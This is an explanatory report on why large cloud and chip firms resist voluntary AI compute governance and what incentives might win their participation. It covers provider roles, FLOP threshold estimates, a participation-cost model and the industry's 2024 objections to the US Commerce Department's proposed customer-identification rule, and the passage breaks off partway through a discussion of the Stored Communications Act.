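# Why large technology firms resist voluntary AI compute governance, and what might secure their participation

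## What is voluntary compute governance, and whose cooperation does it need?

Voluntary compute governance is the effort to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through the companies that own, rent out or sell computing power, without a law compelling them to take part. Developers use this computing power, or "compute", to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Under a voluntary scheme, a cloud company might agree to check who its largest customers are, an AI developer might report its biggest training runs, and a chip designer might help to track where its chips end up.

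Interest in such schemes comes from governments' limited knowledge of the most advanced AI development, which happens largely inside private companies. Officials often depend on what those companies report about themselves. The firms that supply the machines have a separate source of information, since they know who rented how many chips and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that these suppliers should have legal obligations to help oversee their customers. Under a voluntary scheme, suppliers would do much the same work without the legal obligation. Its success therefore depends on firms joining, carrying out the duties and staying in when the duties become inconvenient.

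### Why compute is a point of control

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, but compute is the input that outsiders can most easily observe and withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues attribute this to four features in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Compute is detectable because large training runs need large physical facilities. It is excludable because whoever controls the chips can keep a given user off them. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and an operator can estimate how many calculations they have performed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms controlling chip design, manufacture and manufacturing equipment. Algorithms lack these features and, unlike chips, can be copied without loss and used for many jobs at once.

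The same features give the owners of compute a strong bargaining position. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a resource so easy to meter and deny tends to end up controlled by a few states or companies. A voluntary scheme therefore needs the cooperation of firms that already decide who gets compute and on what terms.

Oversight through compute works best on large training runs and is weaker once training is over. After a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), many people can run it on their own machines. Some gains in ability also now come from using more compute when a model runs, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that dangerous use of this kind would probably not stand out to a cloud company among its ordinary traffic.

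### What a compute provider could do

A compute provider is a company that rents computing power to others, often as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers run their own software on rented processors, storage and networks. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

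A securer protects the AI systems on its machines, which includes patching server firmware and controlling who enters the building to keep thieves away from a customer's model weights. A record keeper stores how many chips each customer used and for how long, so that investigators can trace an incident back to a developer. Verification takes more active work, because the provider asks a customer what a very large job is for and then checks whether the pattern of use fits the answer. Enforcement means acting on what the provider or the authorities find, for instance by withholding a large cluster of chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a training run.

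Providers already do a good deal of this for their own reasons. They keep usage records for billing, and Heim and colleagues found in six interviews with commercial providers that many also collect technical data on how heavily the chips are used and how they communicate. Standard security is good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against state-backed hackers.

Verification is less settled. Researchers have built software that tells AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but they mostly tested it on jobs they had run themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. A provider also cannot confirm details such as which data went into a model without looking at the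 customer's code or data, which customers do not allow. There are early versions of technology that would let a customer prove such details without revealing the rest.

All four roles also assume that the provider and the developer are separate companies. When Google trains a model on its own chips, it has no outside customer to check, and the same management has an interest in both the model and the report about it. In such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by a regulator.

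### Estimating the size of a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in units of FLOP (one FLOP is a single operation on a computer). A provider can estimate it without reading any of the customer's code, from four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × running time in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the level at which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report a training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still used.

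Heim and colleagues reckon that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach it. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. So:

60,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is well above the threshold. Under the same assumptions, about 38,000 chips would be enough, so the published figure either includes a margin or is based on a slower chip.

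A provider that does not know a customer's utilisation can set it to 1 to calculate the most computation the customer could have performed. For example, 10,000 H100s running at full speed for 30 days could perform only 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold, so the provider can rule out a customer with that many chips without further inquiry. A maximum above 10^26 is only a reason to question the customer, who may have run many smaller jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and training. It had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

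The 10^26 FLOP yardstick has also become smaller relative to the industry's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. At 34% utilisation, that much hardware would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

### Pledges, opt-in schemes and exemptions

People use the word "voluntary" for at least three different arrangements, and firms have different reasons to accept each.

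In a pledge with no reward, a firm promises to do something and gets nothing specific in return, though it may gain some goodwill. Leading AI companies made pledges of this kind to the White House in 2023, covering security among other things.

An opt-in scheme offers a benefit to those who join. Under US export controls, for example, the government can approve a company in advance as a "validated end user". The company can then receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment, in return for security and reporting duties. Heim and colleagues discuss a version for whole countries, a "club" whose members get access to advanced chips if they adopt oversight of compute.

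An optional exemption can exist only where there is a mandatory rule. In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. It offered to exempt providers that ran an abuse deterrence programme, a set of security practices against misuse of their services. The programme was optional, but a provider that declined it would have had to carry out the identity checks.

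A little notation makes the differences clearer. Let *c* be what the duties cost the firm, including any customers it loses, and *r* the goodwill it earns. The participation condition, the test of whether a firm gains more by joining than by staying out, is then:

- for a pledge, *r* > *c*
- for an opt-in scheme with a benefit *b*, *r* + *b* > *c*
- for an exemption that spares the firm a compliance cost *m*, *r* + *m* > *c*

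A pledge works only where the duties are cheap or the firm values its reputation highly. An exemption can draw firms into fairly expensive duties because they want to avoid the mandate. If the government never brings the mandate into force, *m* falls to zero and the exemption is worth nothing.

None of these is an outright mandate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one, under which governments would require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to verify every customer above a set amount of compute and turn away any they could not verify. The distinction affects how to read the evidence, because firms have said most about compute oversight while contesting mandates. A company that fights a compulsory customer check has shown that it considers *c* high, but it might still accept the same check in exchange for a large enough *b*.

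### The firms whose participation matters

The supply chain has four main positions. Chip designers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors. Hyperscalers buy them in the largest numbers. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave also rent out AI chips. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models, mostly on hardware they don't own. Several of the biggest firms hold more than one position. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out compute and owns the AI developer Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which acquired the developer xAI in 2026, trains models in its own data centres and rents some of the capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

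The table lists these positions alongside two measures of size, cloud market share and planned spending. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the cloud shares, which are Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026. The spending plans, which do not cover every firm, come from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

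| Firm | Position | Share of cloud market | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Hyperscaler; also designs chips and develops AI | 26% | about $220bn |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler; also develops AI | 19% | about $170bn |
| Google | Hyperscaler; also designs chips and develops AI | 16% | $195–205bn |
| Oracle | Hyperscaler | 4% | – |
| Alibaba | Chinese cloud company | 4% | – |
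| SpaceX | AI developer; also rents out compute | 3% | up to $88bn |
| CoreWeave | Smaller cloud company | 2% | – |
| Anthropic | AI developer; rents most of its compute | 2% | – |
| OpenAI | AI developer; rents most of its compute | about 1% | – |
| Meta | Hyperscaler with no cloud division; also develops AI | – | $135–145bn |
| Nvidia | Chip designer | – | – |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 61% of a market worth $168 billion a quarter, but that market includes ordinary business computing as well as AI, so it is only a rough guide to who holds the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of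 its stock is chips it designed itself. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, and Nvidia also depends on them, since its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

Any plan needs to consider chip ownership and cloud share separately. Meta has an enormous stock of chips but no cloud division, so a scheme made up only of customer checks would miss it. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use to the cloud companies that supply it, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Customer checks at those five companies would therefore cover most of the two developers' compute use.

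The spending is growing fast. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX plan to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald calculates that the first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was about $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. A duty that slows or turns away large customers would fall on firms with a lot of new capacity to fill.

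### What one absent provider can do to a scheme

A customer refused by one provider can go to another or split the work among several. Heim and colleagues think splitting it would be hard. If regulators set the threshold just above the compute used for existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would have to split a training run among more than ten providers to stay under the threshold at each, and few companies could supply even one of those shares.

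The argument holds only if every large provider is counting. If one stays outside the scheme, the developer can place the whole run there instead of splitting it. The capacity required is not large by current standards. SpaceX's AI arm, which had the smallest fleet of the five developers in Epoch AI's comparison, used the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s in December 2025, roughly sixteen times the 38,000 in the calculation above. Epoch AI also finds that a lot of AI compute lies outside the top AI labs, though much of it is presumably busy with other work, which limits how quickly a refused customer could move.

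The effect of a refusal depends on which firm refuses. If Meta declined, the scheme would not cover Meta's own training runs, but other firms' customers would gain no new way to avoid it. If a large cloud company declined, every member's customers could move to it. Joining would then be less attractive to its rivals, who would bear the burden of the checks while losing business, so one refusal can lead to others. Customers may also move abroad. Heim and colleagues expect that rules in a single country would push the riskiest projects towards places with less scrutiny. A chip-tracking scheme could not do without Nvidia, because most hyperscalers depend on its products.

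Partial membership weakens some of the four roles more than others. Better security at Microsoft protects the models on Microsoft's machines whatever Amazon does, and one provider's records can still help investigators after an incident. Partial membership weakens verification more, because a provider that sees only half of a training run may mistake it for a small one. It weakens enforcement most, because refusing a customer achieves little when that customer can sign with a non-member instead.

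## What would a large cloud or platform company lose by joining?

A large cloud company that joined a voluntary compute scheme would have to pay people to check customers, and it would probably lose some of those customers. It would also create records that a competitor, a regulator or someone suing the company could use against it. In return, it might get special treatment, some legal protection and a lower chance of facing a stricter law. With these gains and losses separated, the participation condition becomes:

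B + L + R ≥ C + S + E

The firm joins if the left side is at least as large as the right. Each term is an amount of money per year:

- *B* is the value of privileged treatment, such as earlier access to chips.
- *L* is the value of reduced legal exposure.
- *R* is the reduction in the chance of a harsher mandate, multiplied by what that mandate would cost the firm.
- *C* is the cost of compliance.
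- *S* is the profit on lost sales.
- *E* is the cost of new exposure, from leaked secrets to records that others can use in court.

*C*, *S* and *E* together make up the single cost *c* in the simpler version. Goodwill no longer has its own term. If customers value membership, the firm loses fewer sales, so *S* is smaller.

### Compliance costs

The most detailed public cost figures come from a proposed mandate. The US Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the Department did not know how many firms the rule would affect. It counted 25 core providers for the low figure and added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States for the high one, although most of them probably don't resell cloud services. The average cost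 per firm is roughly $11,000 to $93,000 a year.

A hyperscaler would pay much more than that. The Department assumed each firm would open only 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, and each check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. Amazon has more than 100,000 cloud customers for Anthropic's models alone. A provider that opened a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on checks, before any legal review. In the Department's high estimate, keeping the programme up to date costs slightly more than the checks.

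A scheme that covered only large training runs would involve far fewer customers. The Department estimated that a provider would need 20 minutes to report such a run, but this does not include the software needed to identify what a customer is running, which the verification role described earlier would require.

Companies in other industries have paid similar amounts to join voluntary programmes. The best-known example is ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental impact. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash put the initial cost of meeting the standard and passing an outside audit at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. Managers at all three certified plants they interviewed called the paperwork substantial.

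These amounts are all small for a hyperscaler. Even $60 million a year would be about 0.03% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Compliance costs are a more serious obstacle for small providers, which have fewer customers to spread them over.

### Lost sales and customers' distrust

A provider loses sales when it turns away customers who fail the checks, and when customers who would have passed prefer a supplier that doesn't run them. The cost depends on how scarce compute is. If other customers are waiting, the provider can rent the same chips to the next one and loses only a little time, but if it has spare capacity, it loses the whole profit on the contract.

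Individual contracts can be very large. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic has promised Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. A provider therefore has strong reason to keep such a customer happy before the next contract, but until then the customer cannot take the committed money elsewhere.

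Smaller customers also find it hard to leave. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes fees for moving data out, technical differences between providers and private discounts for customers who commit to a set amount of spending. A provider that joined a scheme would therefore probably lose new business first. The largest customers could also build their own data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to do this, and no outside cloud company could check what it does there.

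A provider that joins could lose law-abiding customers who no longer trust it. They keep confidential code and data on its machines, and a duty to verify their work gives it a reason to watch them more closely. A provider can estimate the size of a job without reading the customer's code or data, but Heim and colleagues warn that oversight duties could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies. A foreign ministry might reasonably object to a supplier that reports on its customers to the US government.

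Nobody has measured *S* for a compute scheme. The Department of Commerce's cost estimate has seven items, from reading the rule to processing reports, but it omits lost business, which could be the largest cost to a hyperscaler.

### Secrets and evidence

Reporting duties can reveal information a cloud company would rather keep private. The Commerce proposal would have required each provider to tell the government every year how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and how many accounts it had refused to open. The Department could not estimate how many foreign resellers the providers had, because the providers treat that number as proprietary. A report on a training run is even more sensitive because it shows how much compute a developer is putting into its next model.

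A US competition inquiry suggests how closely firms guard this kind of information. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to order five companies to explain their AI partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) combines or anonymises some of their answers to protect trade secrets. A voluntary scheme could not compel answers, so its organisers would have to persuade firms that the information was safe with them.

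Records can also become evidence against the provider. Suppose its staff flag a suspicious job, ask the customer about it, accept the answer and let the job continue. If the customer's model later causes harm, the injured party can use that exchange to argue that the provider knew of the danger. Under the Commerce proposal, knowing violations could lead to criminal penalties, while unintentional ones would more likely lead to civil penalties.

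Companies that joined ISO 14001 faced the same difficulty. Potoski and Prakash note that an outside audit may uncover a firm's legal violations. Some firms hesitate to run audits unless lawyer-client confidentiality covers the results, because regulators may punish violations that the firm discloses.

Staying ignorant carries some risk too. The Commerce proposal also covered transactions that a provider "should know" about, so a provider that never looked could still have been at fault. *E* should therefore include only the legal exposure that joining adds. There is no public estimate of *E*, and it would depend on the scheme's wording and how courts interpreted it.

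### A voluntary duty as the template for a law

Joining a voluntary scheme could make legislation more likely, although firms often hope it will make legislation seem unnecessary. Once several large providers are checking customers, officials can point to them as proof that the checks are practical. The Department of Commerce reasoned a little like this in 2024. Its low estimate of the cost of a proposed mandate assumed that some providers had already set up an identification programme and that many already collected similar information, which made the mandate look cheaper.

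If joining makes a mandate more likely, *R* is negative and the firm has one more reason to stay out. A firm that has already joined may see a mandate differently, because it has paid for most of the work and a law would impose the same costs on competitors who stayed out.

A scheme's organisers can also tighten its standards after firms have joined, as Potoski and Prakash (2013) point out in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes. Leaving is hard by then, because the firm has spent money on systems with no other use and may face criticism for quitting. Voting rules offer some protection. ISO, which publishes ISO 14001, changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members who worked on it and three-quarters of all members voting approve.

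A compute scheme could adopt a similar rule, but with so few large providers, each would have considerable power to block changes. That would be a problem if the scheme used a FLOP threshold, because the threshold would need regular revision as computing capacity grows.

### When the provider also owns part of its customer

The losses described so far are those of a company that only rents out machines. The largest cloud companies also build AI models and own stakes in the developers that rent from them. According to Ramzanali, hyperscalers' parent companies are suppliers, customers and competitors of their cloud customers, as well as investors in them.

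The FTC inquiry covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, as they stood in September 2024. The cloud companies held significant equity in the developers and certain revenue-sharing rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Some partnerships also gave the cloud company a say in the developer's decisions or access to its technical and financial information.

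More recent deals are much larger. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Amazon was investing $5 billion in it, with up to $20 billion more to follow, on top of an earlier $8 billion. Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over the next ten years. According to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*, Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI two months earlier. Amazon is therefore invested in two competing developers while also developing its own models.

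A cloud provider has more to lose by withholding chips from a developer it partly owns than from an ordinary customer. If it withholds them from an ordinary customer, it can rent them to someone else and recover most of its income. Delaying a developer it partly owns may also reduce the value of its stake and its share of the developer's revenue. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. The terms may have changed since, but under such an arrangement, a delayed OpenAI product would cost Microsoft money even if it rented every idle chip to someone else.

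Owning a stake does not always give the provider much control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A provider holding these shares could not use them to vote for better safety practices, so its main way to press for them would be through the compute it supplies.

The incentive is reversed when the customer is a rival developer, because a cloud company that refuses it compute loses the rent but may help its own models and investments. FTC staff listed the possibility that partnerships could lead cloud companies to limit other developers' compute as something to watch, but did not accuse anyone of it. A scheme that asked providers to delay or refuse risky customers would make such behaviour harder to detect, because a provider could give safety as its reason.

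The staff also noted that cloud companies may be able to use partners' confidential information to develop competing products. A developer that rents computing power from a competitor could have the same worry about the details it must hand over for a safety check. That worry makes *S* larger for a cloud company that builds its own models than for one that doesn't, unless an outside body receives the sensitive details instead.

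Integration also has advantages for the firm. When a customer leaves, an integrated firm can use the idle chips for its own models. It may also have more reason to avoid a harsh mandate, which could affect its cloud business, models and investments at once. Meta, which has no cloud division, would lose almost no compute sales by joining, so its decision would depend mostly on the cost of compliance and what it had to reveal about its training runs.

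### A worked example

The figures below are invented for a large cloud company considering a scheme that involves customer checks and training-run reports. They are in millions of dollars a year. The last column describes the real evidence for each term.

| Term | Invented value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *B*, privileged treatment | 0 | Some measurements from environmental programmes; a guess for compute |
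| *L*, reduced legal exposure | 20 | A guess |
| *R*, reduced threat of a mandate | 0.2 × 500 = 100 | Research shows that the threat affects firms' behaviour; both numbers are guesses |
| *C*, compliance | 60 | Official estimates for a similar mandate, but not for a hyperscaler |
| *S*, lost sales | 90 | A guess |
| *E*, new exposure | 40 | A guess |

In the row for *R*, a harsher mandate would cost the firm $500 million a year, and joining lowers the chance of that mandate by 20 percentage points. The two sides of the condition are then:

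B + L + R = 0 + 20 + 100 = 120

C + S + E = 60 + 90 + 40 = 190

The firm stays out because the benefits of joining fall $70 million short of the losses. Even if someone else paid for all the checks, it would still stay out, because its losses would be $130 million and its benefits $120 million. With everything else unchanged, joining would have to lower the chance of the mandate by 34 percentage points for the firm to break even.

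These results depend on the guesses. If *S* were 20 instead of 90, the firm would join, and no public data rules out either number. Only *C* has an official estimate behind it, and it is also the term a hyperscaler can most easily afford.

### Pre-emption and the free-rider problem

*R* depends on whether voluntary action can prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) develops a theory of when it can. Consumers who want cleaner industry have to spend time and money to organise and campaign for regulation. If firms voluntarily cut pollution far enough, the further gain from a law is no longer worth that time and money, so consumers don't campaign. The firms may benefit because the voluntary cuts can be smaller than those a law would have required.

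The economists tested part of this theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases more as membership rose. This is good evidence that firms respond to the threat, but it doesn't show how far a cloud company's own participation would lower the chance of a law, which the company needs to know to calculate *R*.

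A lower threat of regulation also benefits every firm in the industry, including those that never join. This creates a free-rider problem, in which each firm prefers to let the others bear the burden.

Suppose five identical firms face the costs in the example above, but each one that joins lowers the chance of the mandate by only 8 percentage points. If all five join, the chance falls by 40 points, which is worth $200 million a year to each. Each firm also gains $20 million of legal protection and bears $190 million in costs, so it ends up $30 million better off than if nobody had joined.

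If one of the five stays out, the other four still lower the chance by 32 points. That is worth $160 million to the outsider, which pays nothing. Each firm therefore does better by staying out than by joining, which would gain it $30 million, and if all of them reason this way, the scheme never starts. Universal membership would reduce lost sales because customers would have nowhere else to go. But even if *S* fell to zero, a member would gain $120 million, still less than the outsider.

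AI developers face a similar problem in deciding how fast to build more powerful models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators but won't slow down alone. In his reading, Anthropic would want any slowdown to apply across the industry.

Free-riding is less of a problem when a few firms are very large. If Amazon refused to join, a compute scheme might collapse, so Amazon could not count on benefiting from outside. Potoski and Prakash found that large firms with the most to lose from a damaged industry reputation tend to take the lead. This happened in the chemical industry with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the US trade association later required its members to follow. A cloud trade association could likewise require its members to follow a compute scheme, though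 a hyperscaler that objected could leave.

### Benefits that only members get

Another answer to free-riding is to give members something that outsiders cannot have. Economists call such a benefit a club good if one member's use leaves just as much for the others. Potoski and Prakash apply the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. Members meet a programme's standards and in return may use its name, which helps customers, investors and regulators tell them apart from other firms.

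There is some evidence that such clubs can work. In their 2005 study of about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, Potoski and Prakash found that facilities with ISO 14001 certification complied with the law better than they would have without it. They accounted for each facility's earlier record and for the possibility that better-run plants were more likely to join. They attribute the improvement partly to the programme's good reputation, but had no direct evidence for this.

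A good reputation may be worth less to a cloud company, because the customers who matter most to a compute scheme are AI developers, who would be inspected under it and might well prefer a provider outside it. Joining is more likely to impress governments. All nine environmental regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment, but only one of the three plant managers described it as a signal to consumers.

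Regulators can also reward members in practical ways. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to firms in its 33/50 programme, which asked companies to reduce toxic releases. But research that Potoski and Prakash review found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms. Fewer inspections are a benefit that only members receive, so they belong in *B*.

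Larger rewards do not necessarily attract more members. Stricter standards make a programme's name more valuable but put off firms that would find them too expensive to meet. Nash found that, among voluntary environmental clubs run by governments, those offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to the programmes' design. A compute scheme could have the same problem if the government attached strict conditions to its most valuable privileges, because *C* and *E* would rise along with *B*.

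## Why did cloud companies fight customer checks but ask for a voluntary alternative?

In spring 2024, trade bodies for US cloud companies opposed a government proposal to make their members identify foreign customers. They asked the government to rely on an optional security programme instead. The most likely explanation is that the large providers already did most of what the programme involved, whereas identity checks would have been new work and might have driven customers away. Some of their objections were strong, particularly those to checks on ordinary customers. Their case against reporting large AI training runs was weaker, and one trade body proposed a version of the reporting requirement that it could accept.

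### How a rule about hacking came to cover AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. It directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The order addressed hacking by foreign attackers, who could rent American servers, steal data with them and move to new ones before investigators caught up.

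In December 2022, the White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of telecoms and technology executives, to study this kind of abuse. Amazon's security chief co-led the work. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce such abuse, because attackers often make their activity look American and providers cannot quickly and accurately tell foreign users from domestic ones. The panel preferred that more providers adopt the methods some already used to detect fraud and abuse.

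The trade bodies later relied heavily on this conclusion, but it had little evidence behind it. NSTAC acknowledged that it had received no rigorous study of the different ways to deal with foreign abusers. Its finding on identity checks was therefore a judgement based on briefings, and it had no better evidence for the methods it preferred. The White House had also told the panel to keep to a voluntary model led by the private sector, so its recommendation against compulsory checks is not surprising.

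In October 2023, a month after the NSTAC report, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Commerce combined this order with the earlier one in a single proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). NSTAC's findings were about hackers, so they applied to only half of the proposal.

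### What providers would have had to do

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product* (2024) lists the details it would have had to collect from a foreign customer: name, contact details, internet protocol (IP) addresses, and means and source of payment. The provider would then have had to verify all of these. The programme would also have had to state when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account because it could not establish the customer's identity.

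According to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a provider would also have had to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it. Steptoe warned that Commerce could find a programme inadequate even if it met the letter of the rule, if the provider had not dealt with the particular risks of its business.

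A separate AI duty would have applied when a provider knew, or thought it highly probable, that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The provider would have had to tell Commerce who the customer was, roughly how many operations the training run would take, when it would start and finish, and what training methods and cybersecurity the customer used. The definition of a large model, quoted in Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, included models that could help with anything from finding software flaws to spreading disinformation. Commerce planned to publish the technical thresholds later.

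Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties could reach a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

### Who spoke for the cloud companies

The industry made much of its case to Commerce through trade bodies. BSA (2024) represents business software companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Amazon and Google belong to CCIA, which made its case in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) represents web hosts, data centres and domain registries, most of them small or medium-sized. Eleven associations, including CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, also signed a joint letter, which CCIA (2024) published.

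A trade body's comments reflect what its members could agree on, so individual companies may have been more willing to accept customer checks. In 2023, Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks on cloud services that host the most powerful AI models. Microsoft belongs to BSA, which took the most accommodating position on AI in 2024.

### False identities

CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that attackers would get around the checks with stolen identities or hijacked accounts. Both cited NSTAC's warning that the checks could enlarge the market for stolen identities.

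That is a strong argument against checking everyone who opens a small account. An attacker may need only a few servers for a few days, and can abandon a false name afterwards. A large training run is different. The earlier calculation found that a customer would need about 38,000 H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, an assumed price, the total would be:

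38,000 × 90 × 24 × $2 ≈ $164 million

A provider would negotiate a contract of that size with a company, and would want to know whether the company could pay. But the customer might be a front for somebody else, so the provider would also need to find out who owned it, which is harder than checking a passport. The coalition pointed out that cloud companies rarely ask about ownership and that much of the information is not public.

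### The cost of checking everyone

The duty to collect and keep identity details applied only to foreign customers, but a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking. All three trade bodies therefore said their members would have to check American customers as well.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compared this with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. At those prices, 1,000 checks would cost between $500,000 and $4.5 million instead of $39,000. The comparison probably exaggerates the cost, because banks usually review more than identity, including where the client's money comes from. The survey also came from Fenergo, which sells software for these reviews.

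One coalition member gave a better guide, estimating that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and over $1 million to set up a programme. That is a one-off cost, but it is more than ten times the highest annual average implied by Commerce's figures. The member stood to benefit from a high estimate, but the expense is plausible because, according to the coalition, sign-up systems collect billing details and cannot check identity documents.

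The total cost also depended on which companies the rule covered. Commerce's low estimate counted 25 providers, while the coalition found more than 17,000 businesses in the census category it thought best fit the definition. Commerce wanted to include services that speed up websites or direct internet traffic, and the coalition feared that the definition could extend to blogs and photo storage. A rule limited to very large clusters of AI chips would have avoided most of this cost.

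### Privacy and foreign customers

The rule would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. BSA wanted a 90-day limit because stored identity data attracts thieves. CCIA expected the rule to conflict with European data protection law and the privacy laws of sixteen US states. It also feared that other governments would copy the rule and use it to find dissidents and journalists.

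These concerns are most serious for individuals, such as people under repressive governments who use privacy services to hide their location, and less serious for a company that rents thousands of chips and mainly wants to protect its commercial secrets. The proposal let providers adapt their checks to the level of risk. But the coalition complained that Commerce had given no standard for when a light check was enough, and that fear of fines would push providers towards the strictest checks.

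The trade bodies also expected American providers to lose foreign business. BSA noted that customers would have to wait for verification before they could use an American service, while a foreign competitor could admit them at once. It asked Commerce to let customers start using the service during the checks. The joint letter added that foreign customers might suspect American providers of collecting their details for the police.

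None of them gave a figure for the lost sales. The risk is probably greatest for ordinary cloud services, which customers can buy in many countries. A developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has fewer providers to choose from.

A voluntary identity check would have made this problem worse, because customers who disliked it could also have moved to American companies that had not adopted it. The trade bodies never suggested one, and the alternative they supported relied mainly on watching for suspicious behaviour.

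### Information that providers do not have

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that providers could not tell when customers were training an AI model. BSA made the narrower point that providers generally could not see a customer's cybersecurity practices or find out whether someone had stolen the customer's model weights, and that many contracts barred them from looking at customers' data.

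BSA's version of the objection is more convincing. A provider can use its records to calculate the largest training run a customer could have completed, but those records can't prove that the customer was training a model at all. The provider would also have struggled to describe the customer's training methods. Commerce could have met much of this objection by asking only for the amount of compute.

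### The Stored Communications Act

The most difficult legal objection concerned the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits what a provider can tell the government about its customers. BSA explained that the government needs a different legal document for each kind of information:

- A subpoena is enough for basic details, such as a customer's name, address and means of payment.
- Other records that do not reveal the content of communications require a court order.
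- The content itself requires a warrant.

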